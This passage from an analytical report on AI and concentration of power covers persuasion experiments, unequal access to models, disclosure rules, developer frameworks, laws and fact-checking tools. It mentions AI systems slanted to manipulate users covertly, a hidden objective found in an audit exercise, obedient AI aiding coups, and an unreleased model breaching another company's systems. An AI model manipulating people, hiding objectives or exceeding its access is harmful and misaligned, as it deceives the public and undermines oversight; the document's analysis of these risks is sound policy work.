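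Restricting frontier systems would not stop this campaigner, who already has a model that shifts opinion by about 9 percentage points. Access to the best methods tested would raise that to about 16. If the campaigner reached 1% of adults, the extra 7 points would move average opinion by 0.07 points before any of the effect faded. The owner of an assistant used by a third of adults could move average opinion by about 0.7 points by shifting its users 2 points. For national opinion, many small campaigners with excellent tools are therefore less dangerous than one large company or government with exclusive use of them.

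Some harms require persuading only a few people, though, so average opinion is the wrong measure for them. A recruiter for a violent group may need to convince only twenty people, and other persuaders with equally good tools won't undo the attack those recruits carry out. Fraud is similar. These cases resemble the weapon in the table, so Forethought's advice is more convincing for elections than for recruitment and fraud.

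Developers could share a model that argues well without sharing everything that makes it more persuasive. A member of parliament who wants to understand a bill needs a capable model, but not a reward model trained on data about how people's opinions changed. However, withholding such reward models and their training data protects the advantage of large developers, which can collect the data themselves. Giving auditors access to both would let them check how persuasive a company's systems were without giving the tools to every campaigner.

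### Open research and the gatekeeper problem

Some researchers think AI companies should not choose who gets access. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he argues that fear of misuse has led people to accept a handful of companies deciding who can work at the frontier and which research they can do.

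Konwinski's main comparison is with the internet. Telecommunications and computing companies had strong incentives to keep its infrastructure closed, but Vint Cerf's work on open protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's design for the web let people build on it without asking permission. Konwinski also argues from safety. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he thinks AI needs the same scrutiny.

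Konwinski gives an example of what can happen when companies decide alone. Anthropic adopted a policy under which one of its products could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Researchers protested, and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski's main complaint is that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make. The episode is also relevant to premise 4, because a developer was prepared to change some users' answers without telling them.

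By releasing Mythos selectively, Anthropic decided who could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Plotters and governments can also see from such an arrangement which company to infiltrate or pressure. Public criteria and an independent appeals body would make the choice less arbitrary, but the company would still have the model.

The internet comparison has limits. Open protocols didn't give their users a means of mass killing, and a developer who discovers that an open-weight model does can't recall it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, publishing a model's weights can therefore require a new assessment. Konwinski doesn't argue for openness at all costs. He proposes a shared research institution, which he calls a commons, with enough resources to work at the frontier.

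### Access for legislatures, courts and journalists

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she would especially like legislatures and courts to have excellent AI systems, so that the executive isn't the only branch that has them. She would also give investigative journalists the best models. Both steps would reduce the inequality in premise 1 for the people best placed to prevent what premise 5 describes.

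Equal access has to include inference compute. At about $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, renting 0.1% of the compute OpenAI used in December 2025 would cost about $30 million a year. A national legislature could afford that, but most newspapers couldn't. Journalists would need a subsidy, preferably from a fund that the sitting government doesn't control.

If a court or newsroom relied on one developer's model, that model could be used to manipulate it. Buying access from several developers would make a hidden slant easier to notice. A developer could still withdraw its service, and the executive branch could pressure it to do so. Long contracts and a budget set by law would make this harder.

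Forethought is hopeful about contracts more generally, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. If the terms forbid partisan use of an AI system, a president would need the company's consent to remove them or would need to find another supplier. Contracts can also give both sides a veto over particularly dangerous projects.

The case for equal access rests on reasoning so far. It would take a trial to show whether a parliamentary committee with a thousand AI agents finds abuses it would otherwise miss. Committees also need the legal power to demand documents, which a better model doesn't provide.

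### Public compute

Konwinski's commons would combine public and philanthropic money with contributions from companies. It would give researchers large amounts of compute and access to leading models, so they could work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory.

This only partly addresses the hardware side of premise 1. Of the five developers that Epoch AI studied, SpaceXAI used the least compute in December 2025. Renting that much would cost about $11 billion a year at the same price. Konwinski admits that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but he hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to designs and safety methods that richer laboratories overlook.

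A much smaller public cluster could still be useful for testing. The experiments on persuasion needed far less compute than training a frontier model, and independent researchers could use it to repeat them on each new open-weight model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, provided for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

Whoever pays for a public cluster can close it or take it over. If the executive branch ran it, the head of state might gain more compute from it than anyone else. Putting universities or several public bodies in control would reduce this danger but slow down decisions.

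### Disclosure of internal models and compute use

Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do, including models used only internally, and to report who uses their AI systems, for what purpose and with how much compute. Where full publication would be dangerous, it proposes sharing the information with employees, officials, members of all major parties and expert bodies, with auditors checking that the redactions were not excessive.

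It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and designing AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would partly replace the human staff who might once have leaked the plan. But a plotter could try to switch them off or swamp them with false alarms.

OpenAI already does some of this voluntarily. Its Preparedness Framework covers AI agents that it deploys only internally, if they are a substantial advance in capability, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results. But OpenAI promises to publish results only for major deployments, and it may redact them. Its leadership makes the final decisions under the framework, with oversight from a board committee.

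SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest developers to regularly send a California state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also protects employees who report such risks. But the summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also come from certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control, so the summaries need not mention an internal model that is exceptionally good at winning elections.

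Reports on compute use would reveal a large secret training run more easily than a biased assistant, because adding a slant takes almost no compute. Finding a slant requires deeper access, like that given to the teams that uncovered the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 exercise. Their success is some of the best evidence that such disclosure can work.

### Rules in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

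Developers can also train models to refuse to take part. Rules against hidden influence address premise 4, and rules against helping with a power grab address premise 5.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models instructs Claude never to help a person or group seize extreme, illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is close to Forethought's, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or official might. The constitution also forbids manipulating users, and says that influence Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong. However, the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models and doesn't fully cover some of its specialised ones.

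OpenAI (2025) says its Model Spec aims to make models useful, prevent serious harm, and protect the company from legal and reputational damage. The Spec has barred political content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their views, while allowing persuasive political writing for a general audience. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalising messages increased persuasion much less than telling a model to use more facts, so the rule leaves campaigners free to use the more effective method. The rule may still protect people with specific vulnerabilities, a possibility those experiments didn't test.

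Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as partly a target and says that models don't yet follow it perfectly. Publishing the rules gives outsiders a standard to test models against, but a company can rewrite its rules, and a model without guardrails won't follow them. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use such models and recording what the models do. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could later check whether someone had altered it.

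Rules also need interpreting. Forethought considers three ways for an AI system to handle an unclear case and finds a danger in each:

- The system could follow what the authors of the rule meant, but then the authors could have intentions that no other reader could see.
- It could follow the judgement of a committee, but then the committee could use obedient AI systems to stage a coup. Human officials would ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of a president, whereas these systems might not.
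- It could decide for itself what a reasonable reading is, but then someone might find a loophole that it accepts.

Forethought proposes searching in advance for as many difficult cases as possible, including absurd ones, and testing both the rules and the models on them.

Hadshar favors a related idea, "law-following AI", in which developers train government AI systems never to break the law. Such a system might refuse to help dissolve a legislature unconstitutionally. It would be less useful against a leader who enforced every minor regulation, but only against opponents, or who had a majority large enough to change the law first.

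### Persuasion in company frameworks and the law

In 2023 OpenAI planned to track persuasion as a serious risk alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and autonomous AI. In the first version of its framework, the highest level of persuasion risk was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the framework's second version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, and the harm wasn't possible with earlier tools and would be immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria but didn't go through them individually.

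The criteria suit weapons better than a gradual loss of democratic control. Researchers can measure persuasion, but the severity of its harm is harder to establish, because a stolen election may kill nobody and voters can often reverse a bad result later. If persuasion helped a group end elections, the harm could be severe and irreversible, but it would also depend on many other people's decisions.

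OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole. It kept the Model Spec's ban on political manipulation, forbade the use of its products for campaigning or lobbying, and continued to investigate influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop testing models for persuasion before release. Investigations can catch customers who break the rules, but they don't reveal how persuasive an unreleased model would be if its owner used it.

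In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of AI persuasion but thought this was no excuse for OpenAI to stop tracking it. He reported that output from OpenAI's own model o3 described the company's reasoning as coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research.

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added a harmful manipulation threshold to its own framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. "Substantially" leaves a lot to judgement, such as whether it covers an effect that mostly fades within months, as the AI's effect did in the contests with expert humans.

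European regulation addresses manipulation more explicitly than American law does. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of this risk includes attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, so it would cover manipulation of both the voters and the generals in Forethought's scenarios. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show compliance with the EU's AI Act in another way.

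*Safety Security Framework* (2025) is a sample framework on the website of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Under it, a developer defines levels of capability for each risk, describes the protections needed at each level, and estimates when its models may reach the next level. The developer then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In May 2026, a year after dropping persuasion from its voluntary policy, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote it to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU Code. This is modest evidence that regulation can lead a company to address a risk it had chosen to drop, though a written assessment doesn't show that anyone is safer.

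OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework may set its threshold too high to cover political manipulation. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines systemic risk as an incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. If that definition also governs the section on manipulation, a model could swing an election without meeting it. OpenAI's older framework may change too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the older document, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

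In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could help uncover misuse by a company's executives. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can stop complying. It also gives little protection against a president who wants to misuse AI with the companies' help.

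### Tools for tracing and checking claims

Another approach is to make the public and its institutions harder to mislead, which would weaken premises 3 and 4 even if access to AI stayed unequal. Hadshar argues for this in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*. She wrote the note in half an hour and made it deliberately one-sided because she expected others to argue the opposite.

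Some of the tools she has in mind would trace a claim back to its origin, highlight rhetoric, or track how reliable a source has been. Others would forecast the effects of a policy, warn an official who was about to make a bad decision, or help journalists search public records.

Her main argument is that people who understand their own interests are harder to recruit for a power grab, and that public support makes it easier for judges and legislators to resist one. Unlike most other remedies, these tools need no new law or permission from an AI company, so they could still work if governments and developers failed to act.

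Hadshar acknowledges that getting people to adopt such tools is difficult, but argues that some would help even if only a few people used them. An example from Peru supports her argument. Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of viewers, broadcast the video that brought down Fujimori's government. Other tools would work only if many people used and trusted them. Most people who use chatbots for news don't often click through to the source, so many would probably ignore a tool that showed them where a claim came from.

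The tools would also miss some kinds of manipulation. In the tram example, tracing would confirm that all ten facts came from good sources, and there might be no loaded language to highlight. The resident would need a tool that looked for the ten missing facts, which requires judging what matters. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops technical records of where images and other content come from. These records can expose a forged video of a general but not a misleading selection of true statements.

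In experiments, live warnings about manipulative tactics greatly reduced a chatbot's influence. But a company that owns a phone's operating system or a browser could make tools that give such warnings hard to install.

If most of a country trusted one fact-checking tool, its owner could slant it without many people noticing, so several independent ones would be safer. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a tool for helping citizens coordinate could also help plotters coordinate.

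### Remedies that move power from one group to another

Hadshar also worries that some remedies make one group less likely to seize power but another more likely to. Audits for secret loyalties could stop a chief executive from staging a coup. But a well-meaning company might want a hidden way to switch off its systems if a president misused them, and the same audits would remove it. Government oversight of developers restrains their executives but also gives officials more opportunities for abuse. She sees no reliable way to tell whether a company or a government would be safer to trust.

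Forethought expects the protections to help, even though anyone trying to seize power would also try to remove them. It reasons that many leaders may be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't plan for years to get it. Removing a safeguard also alerts other powerful people, who have their own reasons to object. Forethought adds that leaders who don't yet know who will have the chance to seize power should all want protection from whoever does. This argument is strongest now and weakens as one developer or government pulls ahead. Protections that slow ordinary work are easier to remove, so Forethought recommends research into protections that interfere less.

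On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called on leading developers to accept common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to raise those limits as safety improves. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Under the plan, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) describes it, the rules should not give any one company a monopoly.

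Limiting development would avoid one problem with restricted release, because insiders could not have a system that nobody had built. However, OpenAI's concern is loss of human control over AI, and its first condition is that developers can monitor their systems' behaviour. Such monitoring wouldn't stop a chief executive from using a system to manipulate people. The limits would also need outside inspectors, because a developer that cheated would gain the exclusive access that Forethought fears.

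Putting all frontier development into a single national project would be the most extreme restriction. It could reduce racing between companies and make models harder to steal. But Forethought warns that outsiders might not know enough to audit the project, and that the army and government would depend on one supplier. If a government went ahead, Forethought would want courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several organisations to sell access to its models.

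Hadshar and her colleague Will MacAskill favour an international version modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that managed the global satellite network. An international body would govern development but contract the work to several private companies, so that each had rivals of similar ability. Hadshar notes that this works only if AI does not improve AI very rapidly, because one company could then leave the others behind.
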